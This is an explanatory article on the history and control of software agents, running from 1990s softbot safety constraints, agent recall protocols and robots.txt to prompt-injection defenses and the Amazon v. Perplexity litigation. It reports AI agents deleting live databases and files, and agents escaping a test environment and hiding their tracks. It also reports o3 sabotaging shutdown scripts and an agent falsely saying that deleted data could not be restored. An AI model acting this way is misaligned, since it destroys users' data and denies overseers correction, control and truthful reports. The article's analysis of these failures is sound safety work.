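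Defenses often perform better in their inventors' tests than against a determined attacker. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defenses, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in the original tests. They adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two months later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

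A more dependable approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in the wrong text, and to restrict what can happen next. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues did this in 2025 with their CaMeL system. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program of steps. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before each action. This is close to Agent Tcl's design, in which the untrusted interpreter could reach a file only through the trusted one.

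With CaMeL, agents completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% without it. Some tasks, such as "do whatever is on the list in this email", are hard to plan before reading the material. People also have to write the rules, and a system that requests approval too often may train its users to click "yes". CaMeL stops hostile text from adding new steps, but the text can still give the agent false information. If a shop's page gives a false price, the agent will follow its plan correctly and report that price, as a 1990s agent with a perfect execution trace would have.

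## How to stop an obedient agent from doing damage

Even without an attacker, an agent can do damage by carrying out its owner's request. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of a softbot told to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable papers that nobody had copied to tape. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which put a robot's duty not to injure people above its duty to obey them.

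The user never mentioned the papers, since people rarely list everything they want to keep. One remedy is a utility function, which scores every state of the world so that the agent can choose the plan with the best outcome. Weld and Etzioni rejected this because the agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. They also rejected making the agent prove in a general logic that each action was harmless, because they thought it would take too much computing. In their more limited method, the user states a few conditions, and the planner accepts any plan that achieves the goal without violating them.

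### dont-disturb and restore

A dont-disturb constraint contains a condition that the agent must never make false. This one protects files that have no backup:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file, so the condition is that f is on tape or still exists as a file. The agent can delete a file that is on tape because the first half stays true, but the constraint forbids deleting one that isn't, since both halves would then be false.

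Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its request, and Wⱼ the state after its jth action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Here W ⊨ X means that X is true in state W. Any part of the constraint that was true at the start has to stay true after every action, but the agent does not have to repair existing violations. If a constraint protects all of Gore's files from other readers and one file is already readable by others, the agent can leave it that way.

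An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so no set of them can be contradictory. Two constraints, one on P and one on "not P", would together forbid any change to P. Weld and Etzioni wrote that a single constraint on "P and not P" would do this, but by their definition it forbids nothing, because "P and not P" is never true at the start.

Some conditions only need to hold when the agent has finished. A softbot that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, which is harmless if it compresses them again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni expressed this as restore(compressed(f)). For a goal G, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ,

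if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

Wₙ is the state after the last action, and ¬ means "not". The second alternative excuses the agent when the goal requires the condition to be false, for example when the user wants a file uncompressed.

A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's request because it is meant to prevent harm so serious that the agent should refuse an order rather than cause it. If the softbot can free enough space only by deleting the papers, it should refuse the request. A restore constraint is meant to keep things tidy, and Weld and Etzioni assumed that a user who gives a direct order cares more about the order than about a tidy disk. The planner therefore achieves the goal first, then plans the cleanup and abandons any part that proves impossible.

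This order can leave an avoidable mess. If two actions would achieve the goal and only one makes a mess that can't be cleaned up, the planner may choose that one before considering cleanup. Weld and Etzioni had not seen this problem in the cases they examined, and thought this was because most software actions can be reversed.

### The order to delete paper.tex

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. The result is "false" if the effect cannot violate the constraint, "true" if it must, and otherwise the condition under which it would.

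Suppose the planner is considering `rm paper.tex`, the Unix command that deletes the file paper.tex. The deletion breaks the tape constraint only if the file has no copy on tape, so the result is "paper.tex is not on tape". Any result except "false" is a threat, and the planner can respond to a threat in four ways.

| Response | When it is possible | For `rm paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new harm | Impossible, because paper.tex exists |
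| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can make false before the action | Impossible, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | The planner can ensure that the condition for a conflict is false after the action | Copy paper.tex to tape before deleting it |
| Refuse | Always | Leave the command out and look for another way to free space |

The planner must therefore either archive the file or refuse to delete it. If the command deleted only unlocked files, the planner could have confronted the threat by locking paper.tex first.

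Checking an action against the constraints takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of effects the action has and c is the number of basic statements in the constraints. With five effects and 20 statements, the check needs about 100 comparisons. The time for the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing an action leaves fewer plans to explore, which can speed up the search, but the planner may then have to look much further for a safe plan, and might never stop.

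### What the planner has to know

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has entirely predictable effects. They said the most important question they had left open was how to weaken the first two assumptions.

Their own Softbot did not meet the first assumption, because it had to gather information as it worked. If its records wrongly listed paper.tex as backed up on tape, the check would find no threat and the Softbot would delete the only copy. A tape copy would also satisfy the constraint even if the author had since rewritten half the paper.

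Changes made by other people cause a different problem. Suppose the softbot copies paper.tex to tape at 10:00, a co-author saves a new version at 10:01, and the softbot deletes the file at 10:02. The co-author's changes are lost, although the plan was correct for the disk at 10:00. The definition also doesn't distinguish the agent's actions from other people's. If the co-author deletes an unarchived file while the softbot is working, the protected condition becomes false and the softbot has technically broken its constraint.

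The method also depends on the user being able to list what must not change. Even the tape constraint, which seems broad, would let a softbot empty paper.tex, freeing almost as much space as deleting it, because the emptied file still exists. The user could forbid any change to file contents, but then the agent could not edit anything.

### Thrift and vigilance

For tasks that have to use up a valuable resource, Weld and Etzioni suggested a "min-consume" constraint, which would tell the agent to use as little of it as possible. But to find the plan that uses the least, the agent might have to examine every plan, and they had objected to utility functions for the same reason.

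Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni called an agent vigilant if it prevented people from harming themselves, and saw a primitive form of this in programs that ask users to confirm that they want to delete all their files. They considered adding a name to each constraint. A constraint marked "self" would cover only the agent's own actions. If it was marked "Sam", the agent would also clean up after Sam and try to prevent his violations, and if it was marked "everyone", the agent would do this for all users.

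Weld and Etzioni saw several problems with vigilance. The agent has no access to Sam's goals, so it might compress a file that he has just uncompressed to read, and it can't easily detect when he has finished. It might also reject useful tasks and spend all its time looking for accidents to prevent. They expected users to find vigilance "extremely annoying".

### Recalling an agent from another computer

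The planner's check comes before the agent acts, but an owner may also need to stop an agent already at work. This is difficult if the agent has moved to somebody else's computer. Telescript's permits limited an agent's lifetime, but the owner had to choose the limit in advance. If the owner of White's shopping agent bought the product elsewhere on the third day, the agent could still occupy the warehouse's computer for weeks. Researchers used the term "orphan" for an agent that nobody needed any more.

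*A protocol for orphan detection and termination in mobile agent systems* (Baumann, 1997) examines two ways to deal with orphaned agents. In the "energy" approach, an agent has a limited supply of energy, which it uses up as it consumes resources, and it has to ask its creator for more. If the creator has gone, the agent runs out and the system ends it. In the "path" approach, each computer that an agent leaves keeps a pointer to the next one, so the owner can follow the pointers to the agent. The path breaks if one of those computers is down.

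Baumann and Rothermel (1998), in *The Shadow Approach*, described a combination of the two, which their group built into its Mole system:

1. The owner's application creates a "shadow", a small record on a permanently connected computer. Every agent it launches depends on this shadow.
2. Each agent has a time to live, which its host counts down.
3. When the time runs out, the host contacts the shadow's computer. If the shadow still exists, the agent normally gets more time.
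4. If the shadow has gone, or no answer arrives before a timeout, the host removes the agent.

The application recalls all its agents by deleting the shadow. With a time to live of 60 minutes and a timeout of five minutes, the last agent is gone within 65 minutes, even if the owner's computer is switched off. The hosts also keep pointers to where each agent went, so the system can stop agents sooner by sending a message along that path.

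When an agent creates another, the new agent depends on the same shadow and gets only the time its creator has left. If each new agent got a full hour, a rogue agent could keep running indefinitely by creating a replacement just before each check.

A shorter time to live makes recall faster but requires more messages. With 1,000 agents, checking every minute instead of every hour raises the load on the shadow's computer from about 17 checks a minute to 1,000. A bigger drawback is that a host cannot distinguish a deleted shadow from a broken connection, so a long network failure kills agents that are doing useful work. The Navy's scouts had to keep working through satellite failures of up to an hour, and a short time to live would have killed them.

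Baumann and Rothermel designed the protocol to withstand malicious agents. It offers little protection against a malicious host, which could simply stop counting.

### Penalties for side effects

Later researchers tried to prevent damage without a list of protected conditions. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, named side effects as one of those problems. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its way.

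The usual remedy was to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent changed its surroundings. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind based the penalty on what the agent had made impossible. In its simplest form, their measure is

penalty = (1/N) × Σₛ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

Here x is the current state, b is the baseline state, and N is the number of possible states. R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to state s, and 0 if it can't. Suppose a disk has ten possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and paper.tex exists in six of them. Deleting the only copy makes those six unreachable, so the penalty is 0.6. Compressing the file adds no penalty, because the agent can reverse it.

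The choice of baseline raises the same problem that dont-disturb had with changes made by other people. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that others make, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, such an agent took sushi off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it. They then tried comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In another simulation, an agent using that baseline rescued a vase from a conveyor belt to earn its reward, then put it back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both mistakes.

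Alexander Turner and colleagues penalized changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. In 2020 they found that a single randomly generated extra goal was enough to reduce side effects in SafeLife, a computer game with many fragile patterns. However, all of these tests took place in simulated worlds. This kind of penalty also counts deleting a temporary file the same as deleting a thesis unless somebody gives the thesis more weight, and choosing the weights takes much of the same knowledge that the user had to put into dont-disturb constraints.

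### Databases and files that agents deleted

Language-model agents usually don't need a list to recognize that people want to keep their papers and customer records. They have still destroyed both, often because they wrongly predicted what a command would do.

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had repeatedly told it not to make changes without permission. The agent then reported that he could not restore the data, but he did. In the same month Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each file it moved then overwrote the one before.

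A more damaging accident followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Some rental companies could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars.

According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy used for testing, when it had a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this with a digital key that PocketOS had meant for a limited purpose, but the key gave broad powers at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. One command deleted a storage volume without a request for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, and the newest copy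 elsewhere was months old.

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) gives a different account, in which the agent misinterpreted an instruction to clean up unused resources. But the article also prints the agent's statement that nobody asked it to delete anything.

In that statement, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion. The rule's author had foreseen only one way to destroy data, much as the tape constraint still allowed a softbot to empty a file. The agent treated the rule as broken anyway. But a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model may be producing a plausible story.

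Weld and Etzioni's planner would have blocked the deletion only if its description of the command had included the loss of the backups. Without that detail, it would have found that the database had a backup and approved the command.

Similar accidents happened with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The developer later removed the post. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, links to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated these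 as ordinary folders and followed them into the developer's live files. The incident also ruined the project's Git history, and other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup.

These cases show how little time there is to intervene. A recall that takes up to 65 minutes is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, so the protection has to be in place beforehand. A backup that the agent cannot reach keeps the data safe, as evading the threat would, and a key that does not permit deletion blocks the command, as refusing would. Techzine concluded that instructions in a prompt are not enforceable controls, and that cloud services need to restrict what agents can do. After Lemkin's accident, Replit began separating the databases its customers used for development from their live ones. These cases do not give an accident rate, because nobody has counted the tasks in which agents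 deleted only what they should.

### Microsoft's draft code and the shutdown tests

Developers also write general rules for how their models should behave. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* reported that Microsoft published a draft code for its MAI models on 14 September 2026. Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'* describes a 37-page document that requires a model to accept correction and shutdown and forbids it to extend a task beyond what people have authorized. If the model cannot finish a task without breaking a rule, it must fail the task.

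Microsoft's draft code gives its rules priority over the goal, as Weld and Etzioni did with dont-disturb. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, absolute constraints, such as those on weapons capable of mass harm, come first, followed by the policies of the business using the model and then the individual user's preferences. Any violation counts as a failure, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, so a model that broke a rule to finish its task would have failed.

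In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and sometimes tried to cover their tracks. Hürriyet Daily News reports that they had escaped from a closed test environment and were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the incident had been "a warning shot". Like the softbot with the full disk, the agents did harm while pursuing a goal that people had set, but they also broke through barriers meant to contain them.

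Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its code of conduct. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company allowed six weeks for public comment and plans to use a revised version from 2027. A related rule in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Most coding agents are not classed as high-risk.

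Weld and Etzioni's planner checked every action against every constraint, whereas training on a written code only makes a model more likely to follow it. Tests of older models suggest how far that can fall short of a guarantee. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade explicitly told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven.

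The models were also supposed to finish the problems, so their instructions conflicted, and a clear order of priority like Microsoft's might help. But in later tests, Palisade found that models disobeyed the shutdown instruction more often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their rules. The models could resist only because they could edit the shutdown script. In the shadow protocol, the host itself did the counting and removed the agent, so stopping an agent did not require its cooperation.

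## Rules for agents that visit other people's websites

An agent can do what its owner wants and still be unwelcome on the sites it visits. Suppose a shopper who would normally look at two online stores sends an agent to 12. The stores answer six times as many requests for one sale, and they pay for the extra computing. The agent ignores their advertisements. It also sorts their prices into one list, so a store that charges more than the others is likely to lose the sale.

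### Overloaded servers and robots.txt

The first complaints about crawlers, in 1993 and 1994, were that they overloaded servers. Some also fetched the same files repeatedly, and others followed links that triggered programs on the server, such as one that recorded votes. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) recounts that Martijn Koster wrote the first rules for robots after crawlers overwhelmed the website he ran.

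Koster proposed that each site use a text file called robots.txt to list the areas robots should avoid. In *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, Koster (1996) explained that the design ruled out special network protocols and changes to browsers or servers. Members of a mailing list for robot authors agreed on the rules on 30 June 1994. Koster (1994) announced them three days later in *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* and reported that most robots in operation already followed them or would soon.

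A shop's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Disallow: /orders/

User-agent: PriceBot
Disallow: /
```

The user agent is the name a program gives when it requests a page. Before visiting any other page, a crawler fetches this file and looks for a group of lines with its own name. PriceBot's group disallows "/", and every address on the site starts with "/", so PriceBot has to stay out altogether. Any other crawler uses the group marked with an asterisk. Before each fetch, it compares the page's address with the two "Disallow" lines. It can fetch /kettles.html but not /orders/1024 or /search?item=kettle. It also has to skip /searchlights.html, because that address begins with "/search".

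The rules stayed informal for 28 years, and Google noted that developers interpreted them somewhat differently. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) made them an Internet standard and filled in the gaps. A site can now make exceptions with "Allow" lines, and crawlers follow the longest matching line. If the shop added "Allow: /searchlights", crawlers could fetch the page about searchlights, because that line matches more of the address than "Disallow: /search" does. A crawler may visit any page on a site that has no robots.txt file, but it must stay out if the server fails when the crawler requests the file.

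Compliance is voluntary under both versions. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) warned that nobody enforced the rules, and the 2022 standard states that they "are not a form of access authorization". A server normally sends a page to any program that requests it, whether or not the program has read robots.txt. A program can also give a false name, so PriceBot could identify itself as Chrome.

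Robot authors had good reasons to follow the rules in 1994. Many of them knew each other from the mailing list. The largest robots also built search indexes that sent visitors back to the sites, while shopping agents had less to offer site owners.

### The stores that blocked BargainFinder

Andersen Consulting launched BargainFinder in 1995 to compare CD prices. In an informal test by Doorenbos and colleagues, three of eight stores blocked BargainFinder. A CD is the same wherever it is sold, so a store that spent money on reviews and advice had little to gain from a program that listed only prices. Server load is an unlikely reason for the blocking, since BargainFinder searched a store only when a user wanted a price.

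ShopBot's designers limited the number of pages it could fetch while learning a new store, to avoid overloading the site. This limit would not have satisfied a store that objected to price comparison itself.

### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

Bidder's Edge ran a website where people could search more than 100 auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay, and its crawler sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, or slightly more than one a second.

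In 1999 eBay and Bidder's Edge tried to agree on a licence but disagreed over how Bidder's Edge would search eBay's site. eBay wanted it to query the site only when a Bidder's Edge user ran a search. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the site and keep its own copy of the listings, which would make searches faster. After the talks failed, eBay blocked 169 of the network addresses the crawler used. Bidder's Edge kept crawling through proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from.

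eBay sued in a federal court in California. Its main argument was trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. The owner has to show that the interference was unauthorized and caused damage. Bidder's Edge replied that eBay's site was open to the public and that the crawler had done no harm. Even by eBay's figures, it accounted for at most 1.53% of the requests eBay received.

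On 24 May 2000 Judge Ronald Whyte sided with eBay, holding that its servers were private property and that it could set conditions for using them. He accepted that the load from Bidder's Edge's crawler was small, but reasoned that if he allowed it, other companies would send crawlers too, until eBay's system slowed down or failed. By eBay's figure, about 64 crawlers of that size would have equaled all its other traffic. His order barred Bidder's Edge from using any automated program to copy eBay's auction database without written permission, though its staff could still look up auctions by hand. Bidder's Edge appealed, but in early 2001 it shut down and settled the case.

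This reasoning based the damage mostly on a prediction about what other companies would do. In 2003 the California Supreme Court's decision in *Intel v. Hamidi* made such claims harder to win. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six mass emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The court rejected Intel's trespass claim because the messages had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. It did not reject the result in eBay's case, since Whyte had found a threat to the servers. After the ruling, a site could no longer rely on trespass in California merely because it disliked a visitor's purpose.

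Site owners also used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Robert Morris was convicted under for his worm. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In 2016 Facebook won a case under this law against Power Ventures, a company that let people see all their social networks in one place and logged in to their Facebook accounts with their permission to do so. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this permission was not enough once Facebook had told the company in writing to stop.

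In April 2022, however, the same court held that the law probably did not stop the analytics company hiQ from copying LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in. But later that year a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

### How AI crawlers treat robots.txt

AI companies run crawlers, which collect pages for training models or building search indexes, and fetchers, which open a page in response to a user's question. A site's robots.txt file can list both kinds of program by name.

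Taein Kim, Emily Wenger and colleagues at Duke University tested how well robots obey robots.txt files by changing the rules on the university's websites. Their 2025 paper reported on 130 robots that identified themselves, observed over 40 days. The robots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Compliance may differ on websites outside the university.

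TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that 3.3% of AI robots' requests to its customers' sites violated robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024, rising to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. In early 2026 TollBit reported that about one visit in 31 to its customers' sites came from an AI robot, up from one in 200 a year earlier. TollBit profits if publishers worry about robots. Neither it nor the Duke group could fully count robots that pose as ordinary browsers.

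Some of this apparent disobedience comes from disagreement about which programs the rules cover. According to Google's documentation, its fetchers generally ignore robots.txt when a user has requested the page. In December 2025 OpenAI adopted a similar position for the program that opens pages for ChatGPT users. Anthropic lets sites use robots.txt to block its equivalent program.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

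This disagreement became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare, which delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of crawling in disguise. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, with robots.txt files that barred all robots. It then asked Perplexity about them and got detailed answers. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared programs, requests arrived from undisclosed network addresses, labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac. It estimated this hidden traffic at three to six million requests a day.

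Perplexity replied that most of that traffic came from other customers of BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud, and that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through the service itself. It also argued that a program fetching a page to answer somebody's question is that person's assistant, and that the rules for crawlers do not apply to it.

Cloudflare's experiment fits both accounts. Perplexity opened pages that robots.txt disallowed, but only after Cloudflare, acting as a user, asked about them. The test was better evidence that Perplexity disguised its program than that it crawled sites en masse. A company can identify its program by its real name even if it believes the program is entitled to visit a site.

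### One person's browser or a robot

Koster's 1994 document defined robots as programs that visit many pages by following links. An agent that opens one page for one person does not fit that definition. Browsers already come with ad blockers, password managers and software that reads pages aloud to blind users. If a site could forbid an agent because it changes how someone uses a page, it might forbid these too. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, warned in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that letting sites enforce such bans through computer crime law would also deter journalists and researchers, who use automated tools to study websites.

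One argument for treating the agent as a robot is the number of pages it opens. A person might read three pages to answer a question for which an agent opens 50, and one company may run agents for millions of people. The company also decides how the agent behaves and may receive copies of what it reads, which the maker of an ordinary browser normally does not. The site also loses advertising revenue. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Perplexity mocked this concern, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements.

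eBay's offer in 1999 suggests a compromise, in which a program may query a site whenever a user wants something but may not copy the whole site. That would deal with most of the load. It would not have helped BargainFinder, which did only the first of these things, and it would not satisfy Amazon.

### Amazon's case against Comet

Comet is a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in assistant that can log in to a shopper's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) is a letter to Perplexity setting out Amazon's complaints. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, but Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked the assistant in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Kaba also wrote that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it was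 vulnerable to prompt injection.

Amazon sued that November. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' Amazon accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on the Power Ventures case, where users had also given permission but the site had not. An appeals panel suspended her order about a week later.

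On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned it. The decision depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes:

1. The browser on the shopper's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on what to do next.
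4. The browser carries them out on Amazon's site.

On this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges held that the law applies to people and companies and that the assistant is a tool, so the shopper is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith as writing that keeping Perplexity out "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

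The judges accepted much of Perplexity's comparison with a browser, but only in interpreting one word in two statutes. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as declining to set up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

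If the shopper is the one accessing the site, the shopper may also be breaking its rules. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, saw no easy answer. People can hardly check the terms of every site before they visit. Yet Amazon had made its wishes about Comet clear, and Goldman asked why the law should not support those wishes.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider its decision. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September.

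Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the terms they had accepted. Amazon compared such agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

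The latest ruling in the Perplexity case came at the start of December. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. The case has not gone to trial. The August decision was based on the assumption that only the browser on the shopper's device contacted Amazon, so its reasoning would not cover a version that contacted Amazon from Perplexity's own servers.

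### Signed requests and Telescript's ban on anonymity

Much of the argument over Comet and Muse is about agents that do not identify themselves. Since the name in an ordinary web request proves nothing, engineers at Cloudflare, Google and other companies are working on a replacement called Web Bot Auth, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the Internet's technical standards, set up a group for it in 2025. It uses public-key signatures:

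1. The agent's operator creates a secret key and publishes the matching public key on its own website.
2. The agent adds a signature to each request. The signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and a time at which the signature expires.
3. The site fetches the operator's public key and checks the signature.

The signature on an agent's request covers the address of the shop receiving it, so a dishonest shop cannot reuse the signature to pose as the agent at another shop. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests since 2025.

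A valid signature shows who operates the agent, but not that the agent will behave well or that a person asked for the visit. Signing also makes an agent easier to block, so an operator that expects to be blocked has little reason to sign. If sites responded by refusing every unsigned program, small developers and researchers would need approval from whoever kept the lists of trusted keys, which for many sites would be Cloudflare.

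Telescript established an agent's identity before it could enter a shop, and no agent could hide or falsify its authority. White presented this ban on anonymity as a security feature. A shop learned whose agent it was dealing with, whereas Web Bot Auth identifies only the company that runs the agent. But the shop could also have used the name to turn away a competitor's agents, or to quote a higher price to a customer it knew to be rich.

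General Magic could impose this rule because every agent had to run in a Telescript engine. The Web has no common system that every agent must pass through. An assistant inside a shopper's browser uses the shopper's connection and account, so unless it identifies itself, the site has to guess from its behaviour whether a person or a program is clicking.

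## Why roaming programs did not spread, and what took their place

AT&T's PersonaLink, a network on which every agent had to run in a Telescript engine, lasted less than two years. It opened in September 1994 for owners of two hand-held communicators, Sony's Magic Link and Motorola's Envoy. AT&T promised at the launch that "intelligent assistants" would go to places in an electronic community and carry out their owners' instructions. The Magic Link reached the service by dial-up modem, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*. PersonaLink was a closed network with no connection to the Web.

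In April 1996, the Los Angeles Times reported that AT&T's PersonaLink had attracted little business and was still the only commercial service using Telescript (*AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network*, 1996). In July, AT&T (1996) announced that it would close PersonaLink on 30 August as part of a move from its proprietary networks to the Internet.

General Magic depended on licence fees. In autumn 1996, General Magic (1996) reported quarterly licensing revenue of $197,000, down from $2.7 million a year earlier, and cut its staff from about 280 to about 200. It attributed the fall in revenue mainly to its own switch to Internet standards. Pen-Based Computing's *Magic Reemerges From Drawing Board* (1997) also blamed the hardware makers for giving the platform too little support. In a February 1997 press release, General Magic (1997) announced a patent on moving agents and a plan to rely less on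 licensing. It later turned to voice services. InternetNews' *General Magic Out of Tricks* (2002) reports that the company closed less than two months after agreeing to supply voice software for General Motors' cars.

PersonaLink was a poor test of mobile agents because its customers also had to buy a new kind of device (Sony's cost about $800) and join a closed network. The Java systems that followed ran on ordinary computers over the Internet, but they did not spread either, so there must be other reasons why mobile agents were not widely adopted.

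### Tasks that other methods could do

Some of the earliest doubts came from people who were building mobile agents. *Itinerant Agents for Mobile Computing* (Chess, Grosof and colleagues, 1995), which David Chess and Colin Harrison of IBM helped write, presented a design for agents that would roam between servers and deal with each other at an "Agent Meeting Point". In a report from the same year, Harrison, Chess and Aaron Kershenbaum concluded that other methods could do anything a mobile agent could. Chess later admitted that he had trouble finding any reason for an agent to visit several machines, "except that it'd be a way cool thing to play with". Charles Petrie of Stanford University told Milojicic that he and his colleagues had found only one promising use in their experiment, the real-time control of remote instruments.

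Gray, Kotz and colleagues at Dartmouth agreed in *Mobile Agents* (2000) that no application required a mobile agent, and that older techniques could do any particular job just as efficiently.

Researchers most often proposed using roaming agents to search several sites, but this use had a basic flaw. Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007), in *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, explained that an agent grows as it collects results, because it carries all of them on every later trip. If a 10-kilobyte agent visits ten sites, collects 5 kilobytes at each and goes home, it makes 11 trips, and the agent itself accounts for 110 kilobytes of traffic. The results add 5 kilobytes to the second trip, 10 to the third and so on up to 50 on the last, which is another 275 kilobytes and brings the total to 385. Sending a 10-kilobyte procedure separately to each site and getting 5 kilobytes back from each would take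 150 kilobytes.

Network management suited mobile agents better. An agent looking for the busiest connection in a network has to store only the highest figure so far, so it hardly grows. In the same example, it would generate about 110 kilobytes of traffic, slightly more than ten separate procedures would. But only its first and last trips, about 20 kilobytes, would use the manager's link, which can easily jam when something goes wrong. Even in network management, Carzaniga and colleagues knew of no widespread use of mobile agents, partly because companies already had established tools.

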